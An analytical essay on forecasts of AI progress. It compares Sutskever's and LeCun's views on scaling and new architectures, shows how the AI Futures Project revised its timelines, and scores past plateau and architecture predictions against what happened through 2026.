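Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, which 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data, parameters and compute would still improve models but would hardly repeat the leaps of the previous decade, so the field was returning to research. His main reason was that models generalize far worse than people do.

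By July 2026 the emphasis had changed. SSI had made a deal with Nvidia that would increase its computing power about tenfold, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." The company had not yet published a notable model or paper. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) added to speculation about a first release. There was also an unverified rumor at the time that an unnamed smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which might or might not involve a new architecture.

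*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a startup, AMI Labs. In Seoul on October 12, LeCun said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without training for it. Predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but most of the real world is much less predictable.

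LeCun is mainly calling for a different training objective and different data. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, and a transformer could make those predictions, just as it can remove the noise in a diffusion model. LeCun could therefore be right about language models even if transformers remain in use.

According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean-language report of the same event, LeCun says that current AI mostly replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Designing and testing neural networks consists largely of mathematics and software. If language models are strong enough in those fields, they could help to find the kind of system that LeCun thinks must replace them. A new paradigm could therefore be necessary and still arrive soon. LeCun's disagreement with the AI Futures Project is partly over whether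 AI research is more like programming or more like learning to drive.

Sutskever and LeCun both run companies that depend on their being right, and so do executives whose companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to the current approach.

### How past predictions turned out

Few predictions about architecture or plateaus have included both a measure and a date. The four below, listed with their outcomes, are specific enough to compare with later events.

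| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| November 2024: scaling up pretraining has stopped paying off | OpenAI's loss barely fell until early 2026, but capability scores rose faster than before |
| 2025: the timetable of *AI 2027* | Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| November 2025: more scale will not repeat the leaps of the past decade | From February 2026 OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast, for disputed reasons |
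| August 2026: less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November | METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speedup |

The 2024 claim that AI had hit a wall was partly right about pretraining, but the inference that overall progress would stall was wrong, because reasoning models supplied further gains. Anyone who forecasts a plateau has to rule out progress from other sources as well as from the one that is slowing down.

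Sutskever's prediction is harder to score. If OpenAI's faster improvement came mostly from scaling up, it counts against the view that further scaling would help little. If it came from a backlog of research ideas, it is roughly what he should have expected when he announced an age of research.

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure that later data raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group expected a harder milestone, replacing the researchers, in 2027. The group deserves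 credit for publishing numbers that could turn out wrong, but dates that move this far in a year need wide error bars. METR's estimate could also be too high, in which case the August model did better than it now appears.

Announcements that a successor to the transformer is near have fared worse, at least for text. Mamba and linear attention became components of hybrid models, and diffusion language models compete mainly on speed. A forecaster who gave a 64% chance of a shift in each of the three three-year periods since 2017 would have seen none. If 64% was right, the probability of that outcome is about 5%. At 19% per period it is 53%, and at 1% it is 97%. The years since the transformer therefore count heavily against confident forecasts of a quick replacement, but they give little evidence about whether a shift was unlikely or very unlikely.
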